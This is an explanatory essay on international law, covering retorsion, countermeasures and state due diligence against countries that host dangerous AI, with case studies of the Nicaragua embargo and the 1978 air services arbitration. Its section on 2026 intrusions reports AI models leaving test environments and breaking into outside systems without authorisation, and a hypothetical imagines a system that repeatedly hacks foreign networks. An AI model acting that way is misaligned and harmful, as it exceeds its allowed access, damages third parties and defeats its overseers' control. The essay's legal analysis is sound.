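# Economic countermeasures and retorsion against states hosting dangerous AI

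## Retorsion, countermeasures and the duties of a state that hosts an AI system

Retorsion and countermeasures are the two main ways a state can lawfully put pressure on another without using force or waiting for a court. Retorsion is an unfriendly act that breaks no obligation, such as ending an aid programme or no longer issuing visas. A countermeasure breaks an obligation, usually one in a treaty, but international law excuses it because the other state broke the law first. Both matter because international law has no police, so states usually have to enforce their rights against each other themselves. The UN Security Council can order measures when peace is at stake, but it often deadlocks.

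States have long used economic and diplomatic measures against each other, and AI gives them a new reason to. A company can run an AI system in one country that does damage in many others, and the government with the power to stop it (the host state) may not want to. A government that answers with economic or diplomatic measures (the responding state) may rule out force and hacking but can still withhold aid, advanced chips, market access, investor protection or treaty benefits. It can withhold some of these whenever it likes. For others it needs a legal ground, which may depend on showing that the host state has itself broken international law. That is hard to show when the damage comes from a private company's software.

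### Two kinds of unfriendly measure

Lawyers usually start from the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts, drafted over several decades. The Articles are not a treaty, but states treat much of the text as a statement of customary law, the unwritten rules that bind all states. Dias (2024), in *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace*, a paper for the think tank Chatham House, finds that the right to take countermeasures is well established as customary law, but that the status of some of the conditions attached to it is less certain.

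The Commission's commentary describes retorsion as unfriendly conduct that is consistent with every obligation of the state engaging in it. Its examples are limits on diplomatic contacts, embargoes of various kinds and the withdrawal of voluntary aid. Motive is irrelevant, so cutting this aid is retorsion whether a government does it out of spite or in response to a grave breach of the law. Whether an act is retorsion depends on what the two states have promised each other, so the same embargo can be retorsion against one country and a breach of treaty against another.

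A countermeasure is an act that would normally breach an obligation to another state, but that the law excuses because it responds to that state's internationally wrongful act and aims to bring it back into compliance. An internationally wrongful act is conduct attributable to a state that breaches one of its international obligations. The suspended obligation need not resemble the broken one, so a state whose computer networks are harmed may respond by suspending a trade obligation. The responding state must first ask the other to comply and offer to negotiate, and its response must be proportionate. Because countermeasures are meant to secure compliance rather than to punish, they must end once the target has complied.

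The difference between countermeasures and retorsion matters in practice when a government gets its facts or its law wrong. A state that takes countermeasures "acts at its peril", in the International Law Commission's phrase. If it suspends a treaty in the honest belief that the other state broke the law, and a tribunal later disagrees, the suspending state is in breach. Dias notes that good faith might reduce its responsibility somewhat, but that is a suggestion in the literature, not a settled rule. Retorsion doesn't carry this risk. For example, a state can lawfully withdraw voluntary aid even if the accusation behind the withdrawal turns out to be false.

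Politicians and newspapers call nearly every measure of this kind a "sanction", a word the Commission considered too imprecise to use, and states rarely announce that they are taking a countermeasure. To classify a measure, one therefore has to check it against the treaties rather than rely on how the government describes it.

### The order of questions

The first question is whether the measure breaches any obligation that the responding state owes to the host state. If it does not, the measure is retorsion and the legal inquiry ends. Answering this question can require checking several agreements, because a single export ban could be subject to more than one. Two mid-sized trading countries may both belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO) and also share an investment treaty, an air transport agreement and perhaps an old treaty of friendship and commerce.

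If the measure does conflict with a treaty, that treaty may still allow it. Some treaties let a party leave on notice, and some contain a security exception, a clause that lets a party depart from its obligations in order to protect essential security interests. The best-known example is Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's main treaty on trade in goods. A security exception is attractive to the responding state because it doesn't require the host state to have done anything unlawful. The general law of treaties also lets a state suspend a treaty that the other side has materially breached, but the breach must be of that same treaty, and an air transport agreement, for example, is unlikely to contain anything about AI.

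The host state's conduct becomes decisive only when the treaty gives the responding state no lawful way to avoid its obligation. If the host state has committed an internationally wrongful act that injured the responding state, a countermeasure may be available, unless the treaty rules it out. The International Law Commission gives the WTO as an example of a system in which a state must get authorisation before it retaliates for a breach. If the host state has done nothing wrongful, a responding state that breaks the treaty owes reparation.

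The order matters because each step is harder to justify than the last. A legal adviser can show that aid was voluntary with little more than the aid agreement, but justifying a countermeasure requires proof of what happened inside another country and a legal rule that country was bound to follow. For AI, both the proof and the binding rules have been scarce.

### The intrusions of 2026

Until recently, lawyers discussing harm to foreigners by an AI system had to use hypothetical examples. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI admitted that some of its models had left a test environment without human direction and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, another American AI company. *Why U.S. AI models keep "breaking out"* (2026), an analysis from China's state news agency, Xinhua, reports that Anthropic then found that three of its models had accessed or interacted with the systems of three outside organisations.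 This happened during internal tests of the models' hacking ability, after someone mistakenly left internet access available. The analysis also reports that Meta confirmed in early August that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a test.

As far as Xinhua could tell in August, none of this had led to large-scale data theft or lasting damage. The Hugging Face case also has an American company on each side, so foreign states have little ground for complaint. The international lawyer Tsvetelina van Benthem, in *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state sovereignty* (2026), a post on the blog EJIL: Talk!, lists two other incidents that did cross borders: OpenAI agents took over a German website in the spring, and an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website without instructions or authorisation.

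The Australian case is more serious here because the victim was a government. According to The Information's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Government, Prime Minister Says*, the agent reached public and non-public data on the health department's website in June. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters that he had spoken with OpenAI's chief executive and that officials were checking whether other government systems were also affected. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Faces Another 'Rogue' Agent Incident* (2026) reports that Albanese called the delay in notifying Australia unacceptable and that a task force was investigating.

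The prime minister took the matter up with the company. It is less clear whether Australia or any other government has also held the United States responsible as the host state, since a diplomatic protest can stay private. On 2 October, van Benthem described all the incidents up to then as being between companies, or between companies and governments, and treated a dispute between states as a possibility for the not-too-distant future.

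### Whose conduct is it?

To go further, Australia would have needed to show that the United States had committed an internationally wrongful act. The obvious route would have been to treat the agent's intrusion as an American act, but the rules on attribution make this difficult. Under Article 4 of the International Law Commission's Articles, a state is responsible for the conduct of its own organs, whatever their function or rank. It is not responsible in the same way for private companies merely because they are incorporated, taxed or licensed there.

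Under Article 8, however, the conduct of a private group counts as the state's when the group is in fact acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. A laboratory that broke into foreign networks on the orders of an intelligence agency would meet that test, but one that lost control of a model during its own experiment would not. Under Article 11, a state can also make private conduct its own by adopting it afterwards. Iran did this in 1979, when militants seized the US embassy in Tehran and the country's leaders endorsed the occupation. A host government that celebrated an AI system's break-ins as a national achievement would risk becoming responsible for them in a similar way.

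One set of incidents from 2026 did involve state conduct. The UK's AI Security Institute, which is part of the British government, tested seven models with access to the open internet and some safety filters switched off. Xinhua reports that the institute's researchers catalogued 19 actions clearly beyond the limits of the tests, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and found no evidence of real-world harm. Although American companies built the models, a British state organ ran the tests, so running them was British state conduct. Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity at Leeds Beckett University, argues that a state deploying AI in cyber operations should answer for whatever was reasonably foreseeable when it did so, whether or not it intended the result. On that view, weak safeguards or poor supervision would count against the government. However, the argument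 concerns states that use AI themselves and does not extend to a government that merely has an AI company in its territory.

The better question about a government that hosts an AI system is what it failed to do. In the Tehran case, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, did not attribute the initial storming of the embassy to Iran. It still found Iran in breach because the authorities had done nothing to protect the building. This failure was Iran's own, so nobody had to prove that the militants were working for the state.

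### Due diligence

Lawyers call the duty behind such cases due diligence. It requires a state to take reasonable steps to stop activities under its jurisdiction from seriously harming other states. Arguments about this duty rely mainly on two ICJ judgments.

In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than forty sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but its 1949 *Corfu Channel* judgment held Albania responsible because the minelaying could not have escaped Albania's notice and Albania had given no warning. Under the rule the Court applied, a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. The knowledge requirement is demanding. The Court did not presume that Albania knew about the minelaying just because it controlled the waters,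 but inferred knowledge from the evidence, including the close watch that Albania kept on the channel.

*Pulp Mills* (2010) concerns what a state must do once it knows that an activity is risky. Argentina sued Uruguay for authorising two mills on the river that forms their border. The Court said that a state must use all the means at its disposal to keep activities on its territory from causing significant damage to another state's environment. It must adopt suitable rules, enforce them with some vigilance and supervise both private and public operators. If a project may do significant harm across a border, the state must also ensure that its environmental impact is assessed beforehand. Uruguay lost on procedure because it had authorised the mills without first informing the joint river commission. It won on pollution because Argentina had not shown that Uruguay had been careless, so a state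 can meet the duty even if harm crosses the border.

The same reasoning has already been applied to cyberattacks. In 2022 two criminal groups based in Russia paralysed Costa Rica's customs and tax systems with ransomware and demanded $25 million. Dias argues that if the groups acted alone, states with influence over them could still be responsible for failing to prevent the attack, and that Costa Rica could then have taken countermeasures against those states. The argument would have the same structure if a company's AI agent had carried out the attack. *Governing AI Agents Globally*, a Just Security post from the non-profit Partnership on AI, explicitly extends the duty to AI agents. It argues that international law "arguably" requires states to exercise care when they allow AI agents to be developed and deployed on their territory, and that this duty covers harm to foreign companies and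 individuals as well as to foreign states.

"Arguably" is the right word, partly because, as the post notes, state responsibility usually arises for harm that a government could foresee, and an AI agent may do things that nobody predicted. If I were a host government's lawyer in late 2026, I would not rely much on this argument in future cases. Models from several leading laboratories have already carried out intrusions, so no government with such a laboratory on its territory can easily call the next one unforeseeable.

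More fundamentally, it is unclear which right of the victim state an intrusion violates. Many states regard sovereignty as a rule that a cyber operation can breach, either by infringing territorial integrity or by interfering with inherently governmental functions, but EJIL: Talk! records a lingering debate over whether that rule exists. The rule also applies less clearly to a break-in at a private firm than to one at a health ministry. Some governments also question whether the host state has a duty of due diligence in cyberspace. In a 2021 statement on international law in cyberspace, the United Kingdom said that state practice had not yet established a specific customary rule of due diligence there.

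Even a state that accepts the duty will struggle to say what it requires. No treaty sets a standard of care for AI. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, adopted in 2024, is the first binding treaty on AI risks, but its drafters deliberately kept its principles very general. The industry has no settled standard that a tribunal could adopt either. By late August 2026, laboratories and security firms were still reconsidering how to test advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026). A claimant could point to gross failures, such as a government that knew of repeated intrusions and did nothing, but a case based on anything subtler would be hard to win.

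### Is there already a duty to regulate AI?

The larger worry about AI is a system that has harmed nobody yet but might one day harm everyone. The law of due diligence gives a responding state much less to work with in that case than when a system has already done damage. Under Article 14 of the Commission's Articles, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only when the event occurs, so danger alone is not a breach. A state can breach procedural duties before any harm occurs, as the ICJ found Uruguay had done, but the court developed those duties for rivers and factories.

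In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) try to close this gap. They start from the precautionary principle in environmental law, which holds that where harm may be serious or irreversible, scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay prevention. They argue that this has become a general principle of international law and applies to any existential risk to humanity. The right to life in human rights law requires states to protect life as well as to refrain from killing. They argue that this right, read in light of the precautionary principle, already obliges states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction.

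If they are right, a host state that leaves a dangerous system unregulated is already committing a wrongful act, before any accident. But they accept that the exact legal scope of the precautionary principle is disputed and that scientists disagree on whether AI poses an existential threat. Case law also gives them little support. In *Pulp Mills*, the ICJ accepted that a precautionary approach might be relevant to interpreting the treaty between Argentina and Uruguay, but it refused to shift the burden of proof to Uruguay on that basis.

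Another difficulty is who may enforce such a duty. The right to take countermeasures belongs to the injured state, but obligations to protect human rights, as the International Law Commission points out, are not owed to just one other state. A government has a stronger claim to take countermeasures if a foreign AI system has broken into one of its ministries than if it only fears the system as other states do. Dias finds growing support, prompted by Russia's invasion of Ukraine, for letting indirectly injured states take countermeasures in the general interest, but not yet enough evidence that they have the right to do so. Even if the host state has a duty to regulate the system, another state may therefore lack standing to suspend a treaty over a breach.

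### A host state that refuses

The strongest case for a responding state would combine actual intrusions with a clear refusal to act. Suppose a private company in the host state runs an AI system in a local data centre, and the system keeps breaking into foreign networks. The company did not design it to do so and cannot reliably prevent it. The victims include companies and a government ministry in the responding state. That state has sent the host government its evidence and asked it to have the system shut down. The host government accepts that the intrusions are happening but refuses, because the system is valuable and the company has broken no domestic law.

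On these facts, the host state did not carry out the intrusions, and its refusal to intervene probably does not make them attributable to it. But it cannot plead ignorance, as Albania tried to, and it declines to use a measure available to it. The responding state therefore has a serious but untested due diligence claim, which it would rather not depend on.

The two states are both members of the WTO. They also have an investment treaty, which protects each state's investors in the other and lets them sue the government before an arbitral tribunal, and a bilateral treaty on air transport or services. The responding state gives the host some development aid and is home to firms that design advanced AI chips. Its government is considering five responses:

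1. It could end the aid and stop issuing visas to the host state's nationals.
2. It could refuse licences for new shipments of AI chips to the host state, using its export controls, the rules that forbid sending listed goods, software or technology abroad without a government licence.
3. It could suspend the bilateral air or services treaty until the host state shuts the system down.
4. It could put a special tax on the host state's goods and on investors from the host state.
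5. It could withdraw a chip-supply commitment, an earlier promise to allow the sale of a large number of AI chips to data centres in the host state.

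## The US embargo on Nicaragua: when cutting off trade and aid is lawful

The first of the five responses, ending aid and refusing visas, looks like plain retorsion. A host government would probably still call it coercion. The leading case on that objection is Nicaragua's complaint against the United States, which stopped its aid to Nicaragua in 1981 and cut off all trade in 1985.

### Aid, sugar and the embargo

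The Sandinistas, a left-wing revolutionary movement, took power in Nicaragua in July 1979, and the United States at first helped the new government. The International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in *Military and Paramilitary Activities* records that, according to American figures, the United States had given more than $100 million in economic aid by January 1981. Congress required the president to certify, before releasing the aid, that Nicaragua was not supporting violence in other countries, and President Carter did so in September 1980. The United States suspended the aid in January 1981 and ended it on 1 April, when the Reagan administration declared that it could no longer make that certification. Nicaragua's finance minister put the cost at more than $36 million a year and said the decision had also affected loans already agreed.

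The United States next turned to sugar, which it imported under a quota divided among supplying countries. Nicaragua's share in 1982/83 was 58,000 short tons. According to the GATT dispute panel report *United States – Imports of Sugar from Nicaragua* (1984), Reagan announced in May 1983 that he would cut this to 6,000 tons for the following year and give the difference to El Salvador, Honduras and Costa Rica. He said the aim was to leave Nicaragua with less money for its military build-up and for subversion in the region. Nicaragua would lose sales at the American market's favourable prices, and its finance minister estimated the loss at $15 million to $18 million.

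On 1 May 1985 President Reagan declared a national emergency over Nicaragua's policies. From 7 May he banned imports of Nicaraguan goods and services, exports of American goods to Nicaragua, and visits by Nicaraguan ships and airlines. The order, reproduced in the GATT panel report *United States – Trade Measures Affecting Nicaragua* (1986), exempted exports to the "organized democratic resistance", meaning the contras, the rebels the United States was supporting against the government.

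By then Nicaragua depended on the United States much less than before. The American share of its trade had already fallen from 30.4 percent in 1980 to 14.9 percent in 1984, and it dropped to 5.4 percent in 1985. Its exports to the United States fell from $162 million in 1980 to $47 million in 1984 and $20 million in 1985. Nicaragua told the panel that having to buy and sell elsewhere had cost it $93.3 million in 1985. But it did find other partners, and Eastern Europe's share of its trade rose from 1 percent in 1980 to 27.1 percent in 1985.

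### What the Court decided about the economic measures

Nicaragua sued the United States in April 1984, mainly for using force against it by mining its harbours, attacking its oil installations and arming the contras. It also challenged the economic measures as an "indirect" form of intervention in its affairs. The United States contested the Court's jurisdiction, lost, and took no part in the hearings on the merits.

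The customary rule against intervention forbids a state to coerce another over matters that the other is entitled to decide freely. The International Court of Justice gave as examples a state's choice of political, economic, social and cultural system, and its foreign policy. A breach requires both coercion and a matter of free choice. Persuading a state on such a matter therefore does not breach this rule, and neither does pressing it to do what the law already requires. The Court found that American support for the contras met both conditions and clearly breached the rule.

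Nicaragua's lawyers conceded that some of the US economic measures were lawful taken singly, but argued that together they amounted to a systematic violation of the customary rule against intervention. The International Court of Justice answered in one sentence that it was "unable to regard such action on the economic plane" as a breach of that rule, and gave no reasons. The Court may have thought the measures were too mild to count as coercion, or that economic pressure falls outside the rule altogether. Its sentence covers only the measures that Nicaragua had complained of, so it does not show which view the Court took.

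Nicaragua had more success with its claim under a treaty. In 1956 the two countries had signed a treaty of friendship, commerce and navigation, an old type of agreement that gives each side's traders and ships access to the other's territory. Article XIX promised freedom of commerce and navigation. The United States gave notice to end the treaty on the day Reagan announced the embargo, but the treaty required a year's notice, so Nicaraguan ships still had the right to enter American ports during that year. The Court held, by twelve votes to three on each point, that the embargo had breached Article XIX and that so abrupt an end to trade had helped to deprive the treaty of its object and purpose.

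The other economic measures passed this second test. The Court thought the sugar cut did not go far enough to defeat the treaty's purpose. It considered giving aid more of a voluntary matter, so stopping aid could defeat that purpose only in exceptional circumstances. It also thought Nicaragua must have known that Congress had made the aid conditional. The Court found that American opposition to loans from international banks had too little to do with the treaty.

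### Why the security clause failed

Under its security exception, the 1956 treaty did not prevent either side from taking measures "necessary to protect its essential security interests". Reagan had formally found that Nicaragua posed an unusual and extraordinary threat to national security, and a government might expect such a finding to satisfy the exception.

The Court disagreed because of the clause's wording. The GATT exception covers action that a state "considers necessary", whereas the 1956 treaty covered measures that were necessary. The Court therefore treated the clause as not self-judging, meaning that it could decide for itself whether a measure was necessary. The United States had to face a reasonable risk to an essential security interest, and the measure had to be necessary to meet that risk, not merely useful. The embargo failed this test because the Court had no evidence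 of how Nicaragua's policies had become a threat to essential interests in May 1985, when they had been much the same for four years and Washington had criticised them throughout.

The United States did not appear in court to offer any evidence, so the finding is a weaker precedent on the facts than on the law. A government that appeared with intelligence reports might do better. But the reasoning would still be a problem for a responding state that tolerated a foreign AI system for years and then declared an emergency. That state would need to point to something new, such as a first intrusion into a ministry or a sharp increase in the system's capabilities.

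The United States could not rely on countermeasures either. It accused Nicaragua of arming rebels in El Salvador and of raids into Honduras and Costa Rica. The Court said that such acts, even if proved, could have justified proportionate countermeasures only by the countries that had suffered them. The Court was mainly concerned with armed responses, so how far its statement applies to purely economic ones is debatable.

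### The same act, lawful and unlawful

The Court's two findings differed because of the treaty. The Court said that a state need not continue trading with another for longer than it sees fit, unless a treaty or some other specific obligation requires it to. The same embargo on a country to which the United States owed no such obligation would therefore have been retorsion.

The sugar quota is an even clearer example. Nicaragua was a party to the GATT, but El Salvador, Honduras and Costa Rica, which received its share of the quota, were not. If Reagan had instead taken quota from Honduras and given it to Nicaragua, the United States would have owed Honduras nothing under the GATT, even if the tonnage, motive and harm had been the same.

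The legality of a measure can also change over time. The one-year notice to terminate the 1956 treaty expired on 1 May 1986, eight weeks before the Court gave judgment. From that date the treaty no longer prohibited the embargo, although the United States still owed reparation for the first year. A responding state that can wait should therefore check the notice period before looking for a justification, because it may be able to give notice now and lawfully impose the same measure a year later. A year may be too long to wait, however, when the measure responds to a dangerous AI system.

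### Nicaragua's complaints under the GATT

The Court did not consider the GATT because it lacked jurisdiction over it. Nicaragua took its trade complaints to the GATT's own dispute settlement system, which was weaker than the WTO system that replaced it in 1995.

Nicaragua won the first case easily. Under Article XIII of the GATT, a country that limits imports by quota must try to give each supplier roughly the share it would have without the quota. Nicaragua's usual 2.1 percent share would have given it 61,950 tons for 1983/84, about ten times what it got. The United States told the GATT sugar panel that it was not invoking any exception and did not intend to defend itself in GATT terms, because the dispute was not really about trade. The panel found a breach, because nothing in the sugar trade explained the cut, and suggested that the United States promptly restore a proper quota. Raghavan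 (1984), in *Council Accepts Panel Report on Nicaraguan Sugar*, reported that the member governments accepted these findings on 13 March. The United States did not block them, but said it would settle the matter only as part of its broader dispute with Nicaragua.

To defend the embargo, the United States changed its approach and invoked Article XXI, the GATT's security exception. It argued that each country judges for itself what its security requires, and it agreed to a panel only if the panel would not examine whether the exception applied or why the United States had invoked it. The panel therefore found the United States neither in compliance with the GATT nor in breach of it. WTO panels have since deferred less to countries that invoke the article.

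The panel also looked for a remedy that did not depend on a breach, but found no useful one. It could have recommended that the United States lift the embargo, but the United States had no duty to comply and had said it wouldn't. The usual alternative was to let the injured country suspend its own trade concessions, but Nicaragua had none left to suspend because the embargo had stopped trade in both directions. Nicaragua instead asked for a waiver that would let other countries give its goods better treatment. The panel declined on procedural grounds, leaving Nicaragua free to ask the member governments directly. According to the trade bulletin SUNS (1986), the panel added that embargoes of this kind ran counter to the GATT's basic aims, whether or not Article XXI justified them.

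### The campaign against unilateral coercive measures

Many Western lawyers conclude from the Nicaragua case that states may apply economic pressure freely unless a treaty forbids it. But most UN members regularly vote for resolutions that support the opposite view.

The best legal text for the view that the embargo was unlawful is the Declaration on Friendly Relations, which the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote in 1970. It bars states from using economic measures to coerce another state into giving up the free exercise of its sovereign rights. The United States took an active part in drafting the Declaration, and the International Court of Justice relied on it to show that the rule against intervention is customary law. It is fair to ask why the Court did not discuss the economic part of the text.

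Most of the arguments over unilateral sanctions came up in June 2025, when the General Assembly voted 116 to 51, with six abstentions, to make 4 December the International Day against Unilateral Coercive Measures. The United Nations summarises the debate in *General Assembly Proclaims 4 December International Day against Unilateral Coercive Measures*. Eritrea, which introduced the resolution for a group of countries that included targets of sanctions, complained that such measures block access to food, medicine and technology. China argued that they put one country's domestic law above international law and bypass the Security Council. Venezuela wanted the new American tariffs counted as unilateral coercive measures too. Xinhua's *28 countries call for end to unilateral coercive measures at UN* (2026) reports that China objected to such measures again in October 2026, on behalf of 28 states.

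The United States replied that sanctions imposed without the Security Council are an effective answer to terrorism, weapons proliferation and organised crime. The European Union said that its measures target specific actors and spare food, medicine and humanitarian aid. Britain came closest to the logic of retorsion when it said that its sanctions apply only to British persons and to dealings with the British economy. Canada pointed out that several supporters of the resolution impose sanctions of their own.

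Canada's point also matters legally, because customary law grows out of what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it. General Assembly resolutions aren't binding, but they can be evidence of that belief. These resolutions are weakened as evidence because more than fifty states vote against them, including most of the heavy users of sanctions, and some of the states in favour do not behave as if a ban existed. The text adopted in June 2025 also leaves open which economic measures are unlawful. It urges states not to apply those that are "not in accordance with international law and the UN Charter", and even a government with a long sanctions list could say it complies with that.

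Support for UN General Assembly resolutions against unilateral coercive measures has also been slipping. *Human rights and unilateral coercive measures* (2024) passed by 131 votes to 55. The resolution of the same name passed by 122 to 56 on 18 December 2025, according to a voting table in the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *abstimmungsverhalten der CH in der 80 UNO GV* (2026). Support fell much more steeply in the latest vote on the American embargo against Cuba. On 28 October 2026 the Assembly called for an end to the embargo by 130 votes to 17, with 25 abstentions, compared with 165 to seven, with 12 abstentions, in 2025. Global Issues' *Backing for UN call to end Cuba embargo falls to 20-year low* (2026) notes that an additional American fuel embargo was worsening Cuba's energy crisis at the time of the vote, so milder treatment of Cuba is unlikely to explain the lost votes.

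The Western position is therefore the safer guide to current law, although it is often stated too broadly. No customary rule forbids economic pressure as such, but the Court did not rule out that extreme pressure could amount to unlawful intervention. Any such threshold would be high, since ending aid and then banning all trade with a small, poor country did not meet it.

### The EU's definition of coercion

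EU governments vote against these resolutions, yet in 2023 the EU adopted Regulation 2023/2675, known as the Anti-Coercion Instrument, to resist economic coercion by other countries. The law responded to a dispute that began in 2021, when Lithuania let Taiwan open a representative office under its own name and Lithuanian exporters then could not get goods through Chinese customs. It has applied since 27 December 2023.

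Under Article 2, economic coercion exists when a non-EU country applies or threatens a measure affecting trade or investment to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop a particular act, and thereby interferes with their legitimate sovereign choices. The measure need not break any treaty, so an export ban that would otherwise be retorsion can qualify. To decide whether it does, the EU looks at how severe the measure is, whether it belongs to a pattern of interference, and how far it reaches into matters of sovereignty. The EU must also consider whether the other country has a legitimate, internationally recognised concern, and whether it first seriously tried in good faith to settle the matter through international coordination or adjudication.

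The procedure can take a year before the EU imposes anything. The European Commission normally has up to four months to examine a measure. If it finds coercion, it asks the Council, where the member governments sit, to confirm this by qualified majority, normally within eight to ten weeks. The Commission then negotiates with the other country and should normally decide within six months whether the conditions for a response are met. Possible responses include customs duties, limits on imports and exports, exclusion from public contracts, and restrictions on services, investment, intellectual property and access to financial markets. If a response would break one of the EU's treaty obligations, the EU would have to defend it as a countermeasure.

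The EU came close to using the instrument in January 2026, when President Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries, six of them EU members, to obtain Greenland. France's President Macron called for its use. Trump dropped the threat within days, and the EU had still never triggered the instrument. Officials describe it mainly as a deterrent, but its record up to then does not show how well it deters.

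The instrument makes the European position more complicated than a vote against the UN resolutions suggests. A government that regards economic pressure as always lawful would have little reason to call some of it coercion. The EU distinguishes sanctions against serious wrongdoing from pressure on a legitimate choice. The distinction is reasonable, but the country applying the pressure will nearly always think it is responding to wrongdoing.

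### Could the host state complain of coercion?

The host state in the running example would say that its AI industry is its own affair. If it were an EU member, it could ask the EU to use its Anti-Coercion Instrument. Otherwise it would have to rely on the customary rule against intervention, and probably on sympathetic votes at the United Nations.

Its complaint depends largely on what the responding state demands. Each state may freely choose its economic system, and that choice presumably includes a policy of favouring AI companies. Letting a known system keep breaking into another country's ministry is much harder to defend as a free choice, particularly if the host state has a duty of due diligence to stop it. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the EU regulation made a similar distinction. Its preamble treated coercion as wrongful when the pressure was serious enough and sought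 something that fell within the target's sovereignty and that the target had no international obligation to do.

The host state's duty of due diligence helps the responding state even when it takes no countermeasures, because a plausible claim that the host breached this duty weakens the objection that the pressure is illegitimate. The demand should be narrow for the same reason. A demand to shut down the system that entered the responding state's ministry is easy to connect to a duty owed to that state, while a demand to adopt its AI law or close the host's largest laboratory looks much more like an attempt to run another country's economy. Presenting evidence and offering talks before the first measure would also help, especially against an EU member, because the EU has to take such efforts into account.

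### Measure 1: ending aid and visas

Ending the aid was retorsion. The United States stopped a programme worth tens of millions of dollars a year to a much poorer country, and the Court found that this breached neither the customary rule nor the friendship treaty.

The responding state should still check its aid agreements before it stops payment. It is free not to renew a grant, but it may have bound itself to pay instalments that are already due or to complete a loan. Such agreements often contain a right to suspend payment. A donor can also make aid conditional on the recipient's conduct from the start, as Congress did in the American legislation of 1979, which made it harder for Nicaragua to claim that it had been promised anything more. A donor worried about AI could, for example, require in its next agreement that the recipient act on evidence of cross-border intrusions from its data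 centres.

Visa restrictions are nearly as simple, because international law leaves states broad freedom to decide which foreigners to admit. In 2017 the United Arab Emirates barred Qatari citizens from entering during a political dispute, and Qatar sued under the treaty against racial discrimination. The International Court of Justice dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction in 2021, holding that the treaty's ban on discrimination by "national origin" does not cover differences based on current nationality. But a services or investment treaty may promise entry to certain managers or technicians, and a country that hosts UN offices usually has to admit foreign delegates to them. The responding state can exempt those people and refuse everyone else.

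Stopping aid may not exert much pressure. According to the Court, Nicaragua's policies were still the same four years after the aid had stopped. The countries with the most advanced AI companies are mostly rich and receive no development aid, so Measure 1 would mainly affect a poorer country that hosts someone else's data centres. Even that country might earn more from the data centres than it would lose in aid.

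## The 1978 air services dispute: suspending a treaty to enforce it

Suspending an air treaty, unlike ending voluntary aid, withdraws landing rights that the state has promised. Measure 3, which suspends the bilateral air or services treaty until the host state shuts the AI system down, is therefore not retorsion. Unless the treaty itself permits the suspension, the responding state must justify it as a countermeasure. The leading precedent also involves an air treaty and arose from a dispute over aircraft size.

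### Pan Am's smaller aircraft

France and the United States signed an air services agreement in March 1946. From 1960 they let American airlines fly from the West Coast to Paris via London, but not carry passengers travelling only between London and Paris. *Case concerning the Air Service Agreement of 27 March 1946* (1978), the award of three arbitrators published by the United Nations, describes the dispute that followed. Pan American World Airways (Pan Am), which had last flown the route in March 1975, told the French aviation authority on 20 February 1978 that it would resume on 1 May with six flights a week in each direction. Late deliveries from Boeing had left it short of aircraft, so it planned to move its Paris passengers from a Boeing 747 to a smaller Boeing 727 in London, and to do the reverse on the way back.

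The agreement regulated changes to an aircraft of a different size on French and American soil but did not cover changes in third countries. France interpreted this omission as a prohibition and refused approval on 14 March, while the United States interpreted it as permission. The two governments had apparently never discussed the point in more than thirty years.

Pan Am flew anyway. On 1 and 2 May the French police only wrote reports, but on 3 May they surrounded the 727 at Orly airport, and the captain had to fly back to London with the passengers and freight still on board. Pan Am then suspended the service.

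The next day the United States proposed binding arbitration, on condition that Pan Am could keep flying in the meantime. On 9 May the US airline regulator, the Civil Aeronautics Board, ordered Air France and another French airline, UTA, to file their flight schedules. France agreed to arbitration in principle on 13 May but protested against the order. On 31 May the Board barred Air France from operating its three weekly flights between Paris and Los Angeles via Montreal, starting on 12 July and lasting for as long as France kept Pan Am out.

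The ban never took effect. On 11 July, the day before it was due to start, the two governments signed an arbitration agreement and the Board had to withdraw its orders. Pan Am could make 95 flights each way between London and Paris before 10 December, about three-quarters of what it had planned for that period.

France later complained that Washington had kept the orders in place to force it to accept a binding ruling and a fast timetable, although the treaty provided only for an advisory opinion. The United States replied that France had simply recognized the benefits of a quick and binding decision. France had accepted arbitration in principle before the Board threatened Air France, so the threat cannot fully explain the agreement to arbitrate. But the date the agreement was signed suggests that the threat helped to settle its terms.

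### What the tribunal decided

On 9 December 1978, the tribunal held by two votes to one that Pan Am could change aircraft in London as long as the flight remained one continuous service. It also held unanimously that the United States had been entitled to act as it did against the French airlines. This second answer was advisory, but it became a leading authority on countermeasures. The tribunal's president, Willem Riphagen, later led the International Law Commission's work on state responsibility for several years.

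France had argued that the American response was excessive because it took an undisputed right from Air France in return for a disputed one, and because Air France stood to lose far more than Pan Am. The United States considered the two services roughly equivalent. The tribunal agreed that a countermeasure must have "some degree of equivalence" with the breach, but it weighed the principle at stake as well as the airlines' losses. The United States had air agreements with many other countries, so the right to change aircraft mattered to its whole aviation policy. The tribunal therefore found that the American measures did not appear "clearly disproportionate".

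This test was lenient, and the tribunal applied it with little evidence. It admitted that neither side had provided enough to settle the matter and that its own assessment was very approximate. In a separate opinion in the United Nations text, Paul Reuter, the arbitrator appointed by France, accepted that principles count but wanted them weighed by their probable effects. He thought one could still seriously doubt that the American response was proportionate. I think his concern is fair, because a government can claim that almost any small dispute involves an important principle.

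France also argued that the United States should have waited, because the treaty provided for consultation and arbitration. The United States answered that without pressure, a defendant has little reason to speed up arbitration. The tribunal largely agreed with the United States. It found no rule against countermeasures during negotiations, especially when the state taking them offers a faster way to settle the dispute. It also found that a state may take countermeasures before a tribunal is in place, if it does everything it can to speed up the arbitration.

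Once a tribunal can order interim measures, which protect each side's rights until the final decision, an injured state can no longer start countermeasures to the extent that the tribunal can achieve the same aim. The arbitrators warned that countermeasures can provoke a further reaction and should be "a wager on the wisdom, not on the weakness" of the other side.

### From the award to the Commission's articles

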